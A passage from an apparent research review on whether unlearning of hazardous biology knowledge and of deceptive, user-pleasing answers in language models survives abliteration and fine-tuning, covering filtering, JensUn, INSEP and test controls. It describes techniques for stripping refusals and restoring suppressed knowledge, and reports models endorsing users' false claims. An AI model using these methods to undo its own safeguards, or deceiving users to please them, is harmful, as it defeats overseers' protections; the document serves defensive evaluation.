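| RAd, positive sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| RAb, refusal | 48.3% | 61.5% | 61.6% |

Removing the unlearning direction had restored all four RAd copies to between 62% and 64%. Fine-tuning on five samples restored the random-vector copy nearly as well but barely changed the truthfulness and sentiment copies. The refusal copy fell in between. Its unlearning should be the most vulnerable to abliteration, so the ranking of methods may partly reverse under a short fine-tune. However, five samples is very little training data, and the paper describes its models as vulnerable overall.

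The clearest case of unlearning that withstood ordinary training concerns a behavior. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two reasoning models that can answer a question correctly but endorse the user's wrong answer when instructed to please the user. One of their methods, counterfactual distillation, trains a model to reply under this pressure as it would without it. This reduced the share of held-out questions on which the models endorsed the false claim from 71.1% to 1.1% for one model and from 63.1% to 4.9% for the other.

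The researchers then trained the unlearned models for 100 steps on the models' own honest answers to related questions, asked without pressure. The rates rose only to 2.2% in one model (about three more questions out of 273) and 5.8% in the other (about one more out of 103).

The removal was not necessarily deep. Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive replies to unseen questions raised the rates to 78.8% and 80.6%, above where they had started.

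### What could explain the disagreement

These experiments differ in so many respects that no single explanation can be certain. A formula helps to sort the possibilities. Tang and Khanna use it to estimate how one step of deceptive training would affect a model's honesty, and the same reasoning applies to forgotten knowledge. Let L be the model's loss on the forgotten answers, which is high while the unlearning holds and falls if the knowledge returns. One small training step changes it by approximately

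−η (∇L · g)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g is the gradient of the loss on the fine-tuning examples. The gradient ∇L does the same for the forgotten answers. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the new examples also brings back the old knowledge. If they are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on it, and if they point in opposite directions, the step strengthens the unlearning.

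The training data is the best-supported explanation, because Tang and Khanna varied it while keeping the models, unlearning method and learning rate the same. A hundred steps of training on honest answers undid almost none of the unlearning, while ten steps on deceptive answers undid all of it. The honest answers were close to what the unlearning had taught, so training on them did not push the models away from it.

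Something similar may apply to Wikipedia text. Dang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as their retain set, so the unlearning had already trained the models to keep their activations on such text unchanged. Further training on it would then tend not to alter whatever blocks the biology. General biology papers were not in the retain set, so if the block partly interferes with them too, training on them would tend to weaken it.

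This account explains the mathematics result less well, since training on word problems should have little effect on a block on biology. Perhaps a longer fine-tune changes the weights enough to break a fragile block, regardless of what the examples are about. The LessWrong post gives the length and learning rate of its training only in its published code, so it is hard to compare the amount of training with that in the other studies.

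**Steps and learning rate.** The number of steps alone can't explain the difference. Dang and colleagues trained on one sample at a time, in three passes, so five samples meant 15 updates. Those updates restored most of the knowledge in the random-vector copy, while 100 updates on honest answers barely affected the deception results. The learning rate was twice as high in Dang and colleagues' test, which might account for part of the gap.

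Tang and Khanna provide direct evidence that the learning rate matters. They also trained a hardened version of their models against a simulated attacker. After ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples, these models had deception rates of only 4.0% and 10.7%. When the attacker used three times the simulated learning rate, the deception rates were 72.9% and 49.5%. A claim that unlearning survives fine-tuning therefore means little unless it specifies the learning rate and the number of steps.

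The six Llama copies started from the same model and were fine-tuned on the same mathematics, but recovered between 14% and 92% of what they had lost. The unlearning method, or the damage it did, must account for much of this range. Refusal-based methods aren't necessarily safer, because Zephyr unlearned with DPO recovered 80% after training on ten examples. The two refusal-based results differ in model, training data and general damage, so we can't tell from them how well this kind of unlearning resists fine-tuning.

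Unlearned biology may also be easier to restore than unlearned deception. A model that has stopped deceiving can still give a good, truthful reply in every situation, but a model that has unlearned biology has to give a reply that its earlier training disfavors, such as a wrong answer or a refusal. Any weakening of the unlearning may therefore bring back the right answer. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has compared the two kinds of unlearning with the same model, method and training data.

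### Which route each experiment tests

An uncensoring fine-tune could restore knowledge by training away a refusal, by general drift in the weights, or by teaching the content again. Existing experiments mostly test the last two.

| Experiment | Training data | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong study | School mathematics | Drift |
| Łucki and colleagues | General biology | Drift, with some possible teaching |
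| Dang and colleagues | Forget-set samples on the tested subject | Teaching and drift together |
| Dang and colleagues | Forget-set samples on the other subject | Drift |
| Tang and Khanna | Honest answers | Drift, with data that supports the unlearning |
| Tang and Khanna | Deceptive answers | Teaching of the removed behavior |

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) made models forget some of TOFU's fictional authors, then fine-tuned them on the forget set. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, or a form of DPO that trains them to prefer "I don't know" all regained the facts quickly. Models unlearned with the paper's own method resisted relearning better, and a model retrained without the data on those fictional authors resisted it best.

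This comparison probably exaggerates the differences, because Lu and colleagues plot how far each model's ROUGE score rises from its own starting point, and the starting points are far apart. In their main experiment, which used the same model and benchmark, the "I don't know" model scored 0.028 on the forget set and the retrained model, which could only guess, scored 0.381. An "I don't know" model could therefore gain about 0.35 just by guessing again, without recovering any forgotten information.

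### Telling a side effect from new teaching

As a control, an experimenter can apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge, such as one retrained without the examples about Ilse Varnholt. If the unlearned model gains 40 points and the retrained model gains 10, roughly 30 of the 40 points came from something the unlearning left behind.

Tang and Khanna used a version of this control. They gave ten deceptive examples to the original models and looked only at questions where those models had not originally given in to the user. With the examples, one model gave in on 44% of these questions and the other on 31%, far less than the roughly 80% reached by the unlearned models. So some of the returning deception was probably a recovery of old behavior. The control is imperfect because the models had already resisted pressure on these questions and may have been unusually hard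 to corrupt on them.

Such a control is harder to find for hazardous knowledge, because a model trained without the material would require a new pretraining run. One substitute is to train on one unlearned subject and test on another. Fine-tuning the random-vector RAd copy on five cybersecurity samples raised its biology accuracy from 26.8% to 58.1%, about 400 more correct answers. The samples can't have taught it the biology, so they must have weakened the block that the two subjects shared.

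The size of the fine-tune is also useful evidence. Recovery after ten short examples is more likely to be a side effect than recovery after ten thousand, because ten examples contain little information. With a large fine-tune, someone would have to search the training data for answers to the test questions. This search can miss reworded answers, so it works best alongside a control model.

### The missing test with compliance data

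No one appears to have fine-tuned an unlearned model on examples of complying with requests it used to refuse, and then tested whether the forgotten knowledge returned. That experiment would most closely resemble an uncensoring fine-tune.

The tests by Dang and colleagues come close in one respect, because the models practiced agreeing to requests as well as learning content. The researchers presented every training text as the assistant's reply to a request for an article, with the assistant agreeing before the text began. However, the requests were harmless in themselves, and the researchers did not test the same format without the agreement, so the agreement's effect is unknown.

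Tang and Khanna's ten deceptive examples showed the opposite of the behavior the model had learned, and they were enough to reverse the unlearning, even on questions they didn't cover. Compliance data is likewise the opposite of refusal, so it might have a similar effect on a model that has learned to refuse. If the horror writer fine-tuned such a model to stop refusing violent scenes, it might also stop saying "I don't know" about Varnholt. But the effect could be much weaker, because the deceptive examples contained the same kind of pressure that later triggered the deception, whereas a request for a murder scene has little in common with a question about a novelist's birthplace.

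Drift is the main concern for methods that don't rely on refusal, and uncensoring fine-tunes probably vary a good deal in how much drift they cause. The recipe Halloran tested did considerable general damage, while the Qwen fine-tunes Hurtado examined made much narrower changes. Training on harmless mathematics or on ten biology examples restored nearly all the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, so RMU may well not survive an uncensoring fine-tune, even though it should survive abliteration.

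The missing experiment would compare at least two fine-tunes of the same unlearned model, with the same length and learning rate. One would train on compliant replies to requests outside the forget set that the model refuses, and the other on harmless requests it already answers. If both restored the same amount of unlearned knowledge, weight drift would be the likely cause. If the compliant replies restored more, that would suggest refusal had been hiding the additional knowledge.

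## Which approaches leave the least for uncensoring to restore?

A developer who expects people to uncensor a model can keep hazardous knowledge out of its training, choose an unlearning method that is harder to reverse, or make the model's refusals harder to remove. Keeping the knowledge out should leave the least to restore, because an edit aimed at refusals can't bring back something the model never learned. But the developer has to choose this before training the model.

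### Filtering documents before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without most of the material related to biological weapons.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small classifier then scores the rest and removes only those that score above a threshold, so a harmless article that mentions pathogens can stay. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage with more specialized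 text.

Always choosing the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions scores 46%, so a model can do much better than chance (25%) without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models had guessed from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

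The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed by fine-tuning them on the forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. The main safeguard they compared was circuit breaking, which trains a model to make its activations on hazardous text perpendicular to what they were before.

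This is a much harsher test than an uncensoring edit, and it mainly measures new learning rather than recovery. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is more relevant to collateral reversal. It left the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology unchanged, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as RMU did after training on school mathematics.

The tampering tests did not include abliteration. The models also hadn't been given the chat training that usually teaches models to refuse, so they would have had few refusals to remove. The nearest equivalent was an attack that altered activations at five layers, with the changes optimized to make the model answer biology questions correctly. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model couldn't compare the options. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at guessing. We can therefore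 only infer that abliteration would leave a filtered model ignorant, but the inference is fairly safe because the model has little hidden knowledge to uncover.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false facts in place of the missing ones. They had another model rewrite the forget set with errors, then mixed the result into the last stage of pretraining. This seemed to slow later learning of the real facts slightly, but it often raised scores on hazardous biology. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

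### Filtering individual words

A document filter can miss a few hazardous sentences in an otherwise harmless article, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from snippets in English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. In one version, the model processed the medical tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the tokens, so the model never saw them.

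The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When its training data was filtered using placeholders, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger.

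The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach the model medicine later. Rathi and Radford report a much smaller advantage under adversarial fine-tuning, where filtering was about ten times as robust as a state-of-the-art unlearning method. That is still a large difference, but it was measured under deliberate retraining, so we again have to infer the effect of abliteration.

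### Why an uncensored model may comply and still be wrong

Uncensoring a filtered model may stop it from refusing to answer, but it would have to guess, just as a model that had really forgotten Ilse Varnholt would have to guess her birthplace.

Rathi and Radford's chat models with token filtering could still produce medical language when asked common medical questions. But an AI judge rated their answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and about four times less coherent and relevant. The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general instructions, so their poor medical answers don't seem to reflect a general inability to hold a conversation.

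A filtered model can still learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that models with token filtering generalized better from refusal training on medical questions than the unfiltered model. A developer could therefore release a filtered model that also refuses, and someone who uncensored it would get a model that complied but lacked the knowledge. A test that measured only compliance would count this as a complete failure of the safeguard. The model's wrong answers could still do harm, for example if someone followed its invented medical advice.

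Filtering training data seems to offer much less protection against behavior that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. An uncensored copy of a model whose training data was filtered for dangerous biology could therefore be as abusive as any other uncensored model.

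### The limits of filtering

The filter takes little computation to run. O'Brien and colleagues ran it in about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and estimate that the classifier used 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model. But to apply the filter to an existing model, a developer would have to repeat the pretraining, which takes far more computation. A strict filter also discards a lot of harmless text, and standard benchmarks may miss some of the effects.

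Filters also make mistakes. Rathi and Radford found that mislabeled tokens made filtering less effective, but that even a poor classifier could work well if it removed text more aggressively and the model had enough pretraining. This better protection requires the developer to discard more text and use more computation.

Someone can also supply the missing knowledge after release. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, which a web search might provide. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. However, fine-tuning a model and then giving it the abstract defeated every combination of safeguards the researchers tried.

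The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two chips, and the researchers point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000. An uncensoring fine-tune could supply some of that data if its examples overlapped with what the filter removed.

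### Unlearning that withstands more fine-tuning

Developers who have already trained a model still need unlearning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces JensUn, a method that did unusually well in relearning tests. JensUn is designed to make the model answer forget-set questions with "No idea". This looks like refusal-based unlearning, which one might expect to be shallow.

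JensUn compares two sets of probabilities for the next token, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the divergence described earlier. Comparing each set with their average M keeps the result finite even when P and Q disagree completely. The full loss is

λ_F × (JSD between the model's probabilities and the target, on the forget set)
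+ λ_R × (JSD between the model's probabilities and the original model's, on the retain set)

The target repeats "No idea" until it is as long as the correct answer, and at each position puts all the probability on the next token of that sequence. Both terms sum the divergences over tokens and average them over examples, and λ_F and λ_R set the terms' relative weight.

The main advantage comes at the start of training. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next target token. The total size of the loss's gradient with respect to the model's output scores is

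- 2(1 − q) for ordinary KL training
- q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JensUn

With q at 0.01, these are 1.98 and about 0.05. Ordinary training therefore starts with a large push while the retain term is zero and can't counteract it. JensUn starts with a small push, so the retain term can take effect as the model begins to change. In pairwise comparisons with the original model's replies, an undamaged model would be expected to win half the time. Counting ties as half a win, the JensUn model won 48% of the time and a model trained with KL won 36%.

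Singh and colleagues made a small Llama model forget 100 facts about five historical subjects, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They asked about each fact in many wordings, and also after a few unrelated questions with their answers, and counted the fact as remembered if any reply was correct. By this measure, the original model knew 76% of the facts.

They then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 600 steps, either on 200 unrelated general knowledge questions or on the 400 questions in the retain set. The table shows the share of forgotten facts each model could still produce.

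| Method and unlearning steps | Before fine-tuning | After unrelated questions | After retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL, 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

After 400 steps of unlearning with JensUn, the model resisted both kinds of fine-tuning almost completely. It already gave no right answers after 200 steps, but fine-tuning on the retain set then brought back 23% of the facts. A developer who stopped unlearning at that point would have released the weaker version.

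RMU also held up better here than in the LessWrong study. The experiments used different models, subjects and scoring, so the results don't necessarily conflict. RMU did more general damage than JensUn in this test, lowering MMLU accuracy from 59.6% to 49.6%.

### Does a "No idea" target make forgetting shallow?

The KL model had the same kind of target as JensUn. With all the target probability on one reply, minimizing KL on the forget set is the same as ordinary "I don't know" fine-tuning. Uncensoring restored half the facts in the KL model but almost none in the JensUn model, so a refusal-like target doesn't determine how easily someone can reverse the unlearning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, though, because JensUn also used about three times the learning rate and twice the weight on the forget term.

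The difference was even larger in a test on famous people. The original model could complete 91.0% of the fill-in-the-blank sentences about them, compared with 89.1% after training on a fixed refusal and 16.3% after JensUn. Training a model to refuse can leave almost all the knowledge easy to retrieve, but does not always do so.

It is harder to say whether JensUn erased the facts. The judge only marked whether a reply contained the right answer, so a persistent "No idea" also counted as forgetting. JensUn's forget loss relies entirely on the replacement reply and doesn't include the correct answer, which might remain in the weights. FASD has a separate loss that lowers the probability of the correct answer.

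Fine-tuning on part of the forget set gives the best evidence that JensUn did more than teach the model to refuse. After the researchers taught the model the right answers to ten of the 20 questions about Salem, it could answer only one of the other ten. Teaching it two of the five historical subjects for 1,000 steps brought back nine of the 60 facts about the other three. If a general tendency to say "No idea" had been hiding the answers, practice at answering similar questions should have weakened that tendency. The model might still have learned a separate refusal for each fact, but that seems less likely because the unlearning also held up against reworded questions.

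Storing the 400-step model's weights at lower precision brought back none of the facts. Like the fine-tuning results, this is encouraging but doesn't replace a test of abliteration. The "No idea" target suggests moderate exposure to abliteration, while the resistance to relearning suggests that removing the refusal would often lead to a wrong answer. Both predictions are inferences. JensUn's resistance to fine-tuning can't settle how it would respond to abliteration, because editing the refusal direction could disable a refusal that fine-tuning on history questions had left intact.

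JensUn also modestly impaired the model's answers on related subjects. The model refused or gave a broken reply to 4.2% of questions in the retain set, but to 9.0% of those related to the Cod Wars.

### Protecting the refusal itself

If the knowledge has to stay in the weights, a developer can try to make the refusals harder to remove. Abliteration relies on a useful difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. INSEP, from Brugere and colleagues, weakens that difference before release.

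At each layer, INSEP estimates the refusal direction and measures how far each activation extends along it. It then calculates

d = (mean on harmful − mean on harmless)² / (variance on harmful + variance on harmless)

If d is large, the two groups barely overlap along the direction, and an edit can target the difference between them. Training lowers d by adjusting a small set of added weights. Each step selects the prompts that are easiest to separate and re-estimates the direction, as someone attacking the model would.

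Lowering d alone could destroy the model's ability to tell which requests to refuse, so other loss terms preserve its original refusals and its answers to harmless prompts. Another term trains it to refuse even when its reply already begins with agreement. If training succeeds, the model still refuses harmful requests, but in a way that the usual projection doesn't remove.

The defenses ReFAT and ART train a model to keep refusing after someone removes one estimated refusal direction, but a new estimate may still yield one that works. AMRA and DDO plant misleading signals in the activations so that uncensoring removes the wrong direction.

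Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Four of their attacks edited the weights to remove refusals, and a fifth started the model's reply with an agreement. They calculated an overall score by multiplying how well the model avoided harmful compliance, the share of its MMLU accuracy that it kept, and its worst result on three measures of behavior: coherence, answering the question asked, and not refusing harmless requests.

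INSEP had the highest average score across the eight models, at 0.799. The next best defense averaged 0.563, and the undefended models averaged 0.469. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score after standard abliteration was 0.801 without a defense and 0.052 with INSEP. An automated search for a better edit raised the INSEP model's harm score to 0.171, still far below the undefended model's 0.847. INSEP's lead was smallest on Mistral-7B, where it scored 0.629 and ART scored 0.614.

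The overall score matters because some defenses reduced harm by ruining the model. With one of them, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of only 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests.

Circuit breaking was the second-best defense on average, but it gave Qwen2.5-7B almost no protection against standard abliteration (a harm score of 0.797). In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the same method suppressed hazardous biology knowledge quite well until someone fine-tuned the model. A method that suppresses one kind of knowledge doesn't necessarily protect refusals in general.

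The evidence for INSEP is strongest against abliteration, which Brugere and colleagues measured directly and where the evidence for filtering and JensUn is weakest. They didn't test fine-tuning or attackers who optimize a new direction against the protected model. Most of the attacks used directions estimated from prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training data, although the protection also held when the prompts came from a separate collection.

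### Would that protection extend to unlearning?

The INSEP benchmark tested whether attacks could make eight ordinary chat models comply with harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether INSEP would stop abliteration from restoring unlearned knowledge. There are reasons to doubt that it would without changes.

INSEP preserves refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. A question about Varnholt is harmless, but the unlearned model declines to answer it, so the reply fits neither group. INSEP's training data leaves out harmless prompts that the model refuses, since such refusals would normally be mistakes. So nothing in the loss would preserve "I don't know" as the reply about Varnholt, even if the protected model still refused dangerous requests.

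INSEP might also undo some of the unlearning. It is itself a fine-tune, partly on answering ordinary instructions, and training on harmless material has restored knowledge in several unlearned models. A developer who applied INSEP after unlearning could therefore cause a collateral reversal before releasing the model. Applying it before unlearning would avoid this, but the unlearning could then make the activations separable again.

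A modified version could treat forget-set questions as prompts to refuse and similar questions about other people as prompts to answer. Training would then make the two groups harder to separate internally while preserving the right reply to each. This might protect methods such as RULE or LUNAR from abliteration, but it would be difficult because the model would still have to reply differently to questions about Varnholt and questions about other novelists.

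Even if protecting refusals worked, the facts about Varnholt would remain in the weights. An uncensoring fine-tune could still bring them back, and INSEP's results give no reason to expect the model to resist that. Protecting refusals therefore leaves the most for a later change to restore, while filtering leaves the least. JensUn probably falls between them, but its position depends on how much the model still knows when it answers "No idea".

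## How can a developer test for this before release?

A developer can make the changes to the model that users are likely to make after release, then measure whether the unlearned knowledge comes back. The results are easy to misread because a score can rise when no usable knowledge has returned, or stay low when the knowledge is intact.

### The order of the test

1. Measure the original and unlearned models on the forget set, on general ability, and on how often they refuse.
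2. Make two copies of the unlearned model. Remove the refusals from one, and fine-tune the other on data unrelated to the forget set.
3. Check that the first copy now refuses less, using prompts that played no part in the edit.
4. Repeat all the measurements on both copies.
5. Compare the changes with those in control models.

The two changes need separate copies of the model because fine-tuning can disturb blocks unrelated to refusal. If one copy underwent both changes, the developer couldn't tell which had restored the knowledge. A third copy, fine-tuned on compliant replies to requests outside the forget set, would come closest to what users do.

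Tests of general ability should include written answers as well as multiple choice. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and found that models treated with NPO and similar methods kept about as much multiple-choice ability as those treated with methods like RMU, but did substantially worse on open-ended questions. A developer who checked only MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, might start the test with a model that unlearning had already damaged.

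A developer also needs to count refusals separately for general harmful requests and forget-set questions. Suppose the edited model writes the violent scenes it used to refuse but still answers "I don't know" when asked about Ilse Varnholt. The edit has worked on general refusals but hasn't changed how the model responds to questions about her. If the model names a town instead, the grader has to record whether the town is correct.

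### Calculating the gap recovered

The formula is

gap recovered = (after − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

The original Llama model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. Its RMU copy scored 28.0%, and 53.9% once the experimenter had removed the unlearning direction, so

(53.9 − 28.0) / (73.2 − 28.0) = 25.9 / 45.2 = 57%

The percentage of the gap recovered has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, given 1,273 questions and assuming the three scores are independent. The margin grows quickly when unlearning has removed less. If accuracy had fallen only from 40% to 30% and then risen to 35%, the model would have recovered 50% of the gap, with a margin of about 32 points. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology because the gap in cyber security was much smaller and the results more volatile.

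### Controls for abliteration

Removing any direction disturbs a model a little, so the developer should also remove random directions as a control. This control is weak by itself because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most activations, so removing it changes almost nothing.

Removing a matched direction is a harder test than removing a random one, because a matched direction usually accounts for much more of the activation. The developer calculates it in the same way as the refusal direction, but from two groups of prompts that don't differ in whether the model refuses them, such as harmless questions on two subjects. If removing it raises the forget-set score as much as removing the refusal direction does, the gain isn't specific to refusal.

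The developer should also make the same edit to the original model, which shows how much the edit harms a model that hasn't unlearned anything. If the edit lowered the original Llama from 73.2% to 70.2%, full recovery would mean reaching 70.2%, and the edit in the example above would have recovered 61% of the gap instead of 57%.

None of these controls can show that the test would detect collateral reversal if it happened. To check that, the developer needs a model that is known to have the knowledge but refuses to give it. One example is a copy of the original model trained only to decline forget-set questions, which still picks the right answers when it has to choose among options. If removing refusals from this model doesn't bring back its answers, a negative result on another model is weak evidence against collateral reversal. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests the measures themselves in a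 similar way, by checking how well each one distinguishes 30 models trained with the forget-set facts from 30 trained without them.

### Controls for fine-tuning

A higher score on the TOFU benchmark after fine-tuning doesn't prove that unlearning had left anything behind, because fine-tuning can itself teach a model to do better on the questions. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used Phi-1.5, a small model that can't have known TOFU's invented authors because it was released before TOFU existed. They trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on others, which they say concerned different people. Accuracy still rose significantly, apparently because the questions share patterns that help a model guess.

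To check whether retraining recovered old knowledge or taught it anew, a developer can give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They studied what they call benign relearning, in which they fine-tuned unlearned models on text that was loosely related to the forgotten material but didn't contain the answers. In one experiment, general facts about Harry Potter's main characters led a model to reproduce passages from one of the novels. When a model that hadn't memorized the passages was trained on the same facts, its output's overlap with the novel's text didn't increase (0.145 before, 0.141 after), so the passages must have survived the unlearning in the first model.

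Hu and colleagues also varied the training text for a model that had unlearned WMDP's material by gradient ascent.

| Training text | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| General knowledge on related subjects, in German | 43.8% |
| The same kind of text in English | 47.8% |

Training on gibberish is a useful control because it shows whether any training at all would be enough to restore what the model lost. It wasn't enough here, but training on school mathematics restored 92% of what the RMU copy of Llama had lost. A developer who sees no recovery after training on one unrelated dataset therefore shouldn't conclude much from that result.

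The format of the fine-tuning data matters too. Feng and colleagues found that models tended to relearn from fewer examples when this data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. A model that unlearned from scientific papers might therefore look more resistant to relearning in one format, such as papers or questions and answers, than in the other. The developer should test both formats, along with ordinary chat.

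Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test could put into the model. Their example is a string of 100 tokens that Łucki and colleagues placed before each question to bring back knowledge unlearned with RMU. The string raised accuracy to nearly 55%. Specifying that many right answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens can hold about 1,500, so in principle the string could have contained the answers.

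However, this calculation shows only the most the string could hold. Łucki and colleagues built it from only six questions, which couldn't have supplied the answers to hundreds of others. A refusal direction consists of thousands of numbers and could hold far more than 1,500 bits, but a direction estimated from general harmful requests has no obvious source for the answers. For abliteration, reporting which prompts were used to make the edit seems more important than reporting how much the edit could hold. For fine-tuning, the amount of data is a better guide.

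### When there are no refusals to remove

The IDK-AP copy of Llama, which had learned to say "I don't know", refused 0% of harmful requests before any edit. If a developer removed a refusal direction from it and the WMDP score stayed the same, the test would not show that the unlearning survives uncensoring, because the model had no refusals to remove.

The model's refusals may depend on a different direction from the one tested. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unlearning method IDK-AP can produce a high rate of refusals on forget-set questions while the model keeps a substantial amount of the knowledge. If a model refuses only forget-set questions, the developer can estimate a refusal direction from those questions and repeat the test, though recovering the knowledge this way wouldn't show that an ordinary uncensoring edit also brings it back.

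An edit that only partly works leaves the same doubt, as happened with the RMU copy. When Young repeated the search for an edit on the same models, the refusal rates differed noticeably, so it is worth running several searches before giving up on a model.

### When the whole model improves

Training on mathematics closed 59% of the gap in the GradDiff copy's WMDP accuracy, but it also raised the copy's MMLU accuracy from 24.9% to 54.7%. If the original Llama's MMLU accuracy is 63.8%, as Dang and colleagues measured, the copy recovered about 77% of its lost general ability, a larger share than it recovered in biology.

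The whole model had stopped working and fine-tuning repaired it, so the result is not evidence that fine-tuning removed a block specific to biology. Some of the gain may not be biological knowledge, because a working model can use clues in the answer options, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

The copy is still a poor candidate for release, because users who repair it may recover the biology knowledge, even though a general improvement makes it unclear why the WMDP score rose. If unlearning had removed only that knowledge, the repaired model would have scored well on MMLU and poorly on WMDP.

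Damage to the model can also hide the recovery of unlearned knowledge. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) points out that robustness formulas may penalize a rise in the score after a change but overlook a fall caused by impaired text generation. If an edit sharply lowers the MMLU score, a low forget-set score afterwards does not show whether the weights still contain the unlearned knowledge.

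### When the letters recover but the answers don't

The experimenter who removed the unlearning directions from the Llama copies also had the models write out their reasoning. The table compares a sample of questions whose answers changed after the edit with a sample of questions that the model answered correctly both before and after.

| Copy and questions | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
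|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, changed | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, right throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, changed | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, right throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the changed answers had reasoning that supported them. The rest were not necessarily luck, because the copies also reasoned badly about questions they had never got wrong. The original Llama contradicted itself only about 6.7% of the time, so the unlearning caused much of the incoherence.

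These figures allow a rough correction. If 40% of the RMU copy's gain is genuine, the share of the gap it recovered falls from 57% to 23%. If the 40% should instead be measured against the 63% the copy manages on questions it always got right, the corrected share is about 36%. Both corrections assume that the small samples represent the whole gain.

Hu and colleagues found a larger discrepancy. They applied RMU unlearning to Zephyr and fine-tuned it on related general knowledge. They then tested it on ordinary multiple-choice questions and on 70 questions with the options removed, and had GPT-4 grade the written answers from 1 to 10. They also tried fine-tuning after resetting the layer that RMU had corrupted.

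| Model | Multiple choice | Gap recovered | Written answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | | 5.92 | |
| After RMU | 30.9% | | 1.89 | |
| Fine-tuned | 48.1% | 83% | 2.24 | 9% |
| Layer reset, then fine-tuned | 40.3% | 45% | 4.84 | 73% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could choose the right letter on multiple-choice questions, but when asked to write an answer, it mostly repeated the same token. A developer would have concluded that the unlearning had failed almost completely if they used only multiple choice, but that it had survived if they used only written answers. The last row suggests that the model had kept much of the knowledge and that the corrupted layer was preventing it from writing that knowledge down. An NPO copy recovered 83% of its loss on the written test after fine-tuning, so the test wasn't simply too hard.

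Feng and colleagues report a similar split for the 100-token string. Accuracy was 53.9% when they took the most probable letter and 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. Another of their tests searched for short prompts that would produce the right answer. RMU and NPO both made it much harder to get the correct letter as the model's next word. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU still made it harder to get the right one, but NPO made it easier than in the original model. They recommend reporting every result in several formats, and on this evidence changing the format can reverse the ranking of two methods.

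### When a refusal looks like forgetting

Łucki and colleagues used DPO to train a copy of Zephyr to refuse biology questions. Ten examples of general biology brought most of the knowledge back, even though this copy had scored slightly lower on WMDP than the RMU and NPO copies. Judged by that score alone, safety training would be the best unlearning method of the three.

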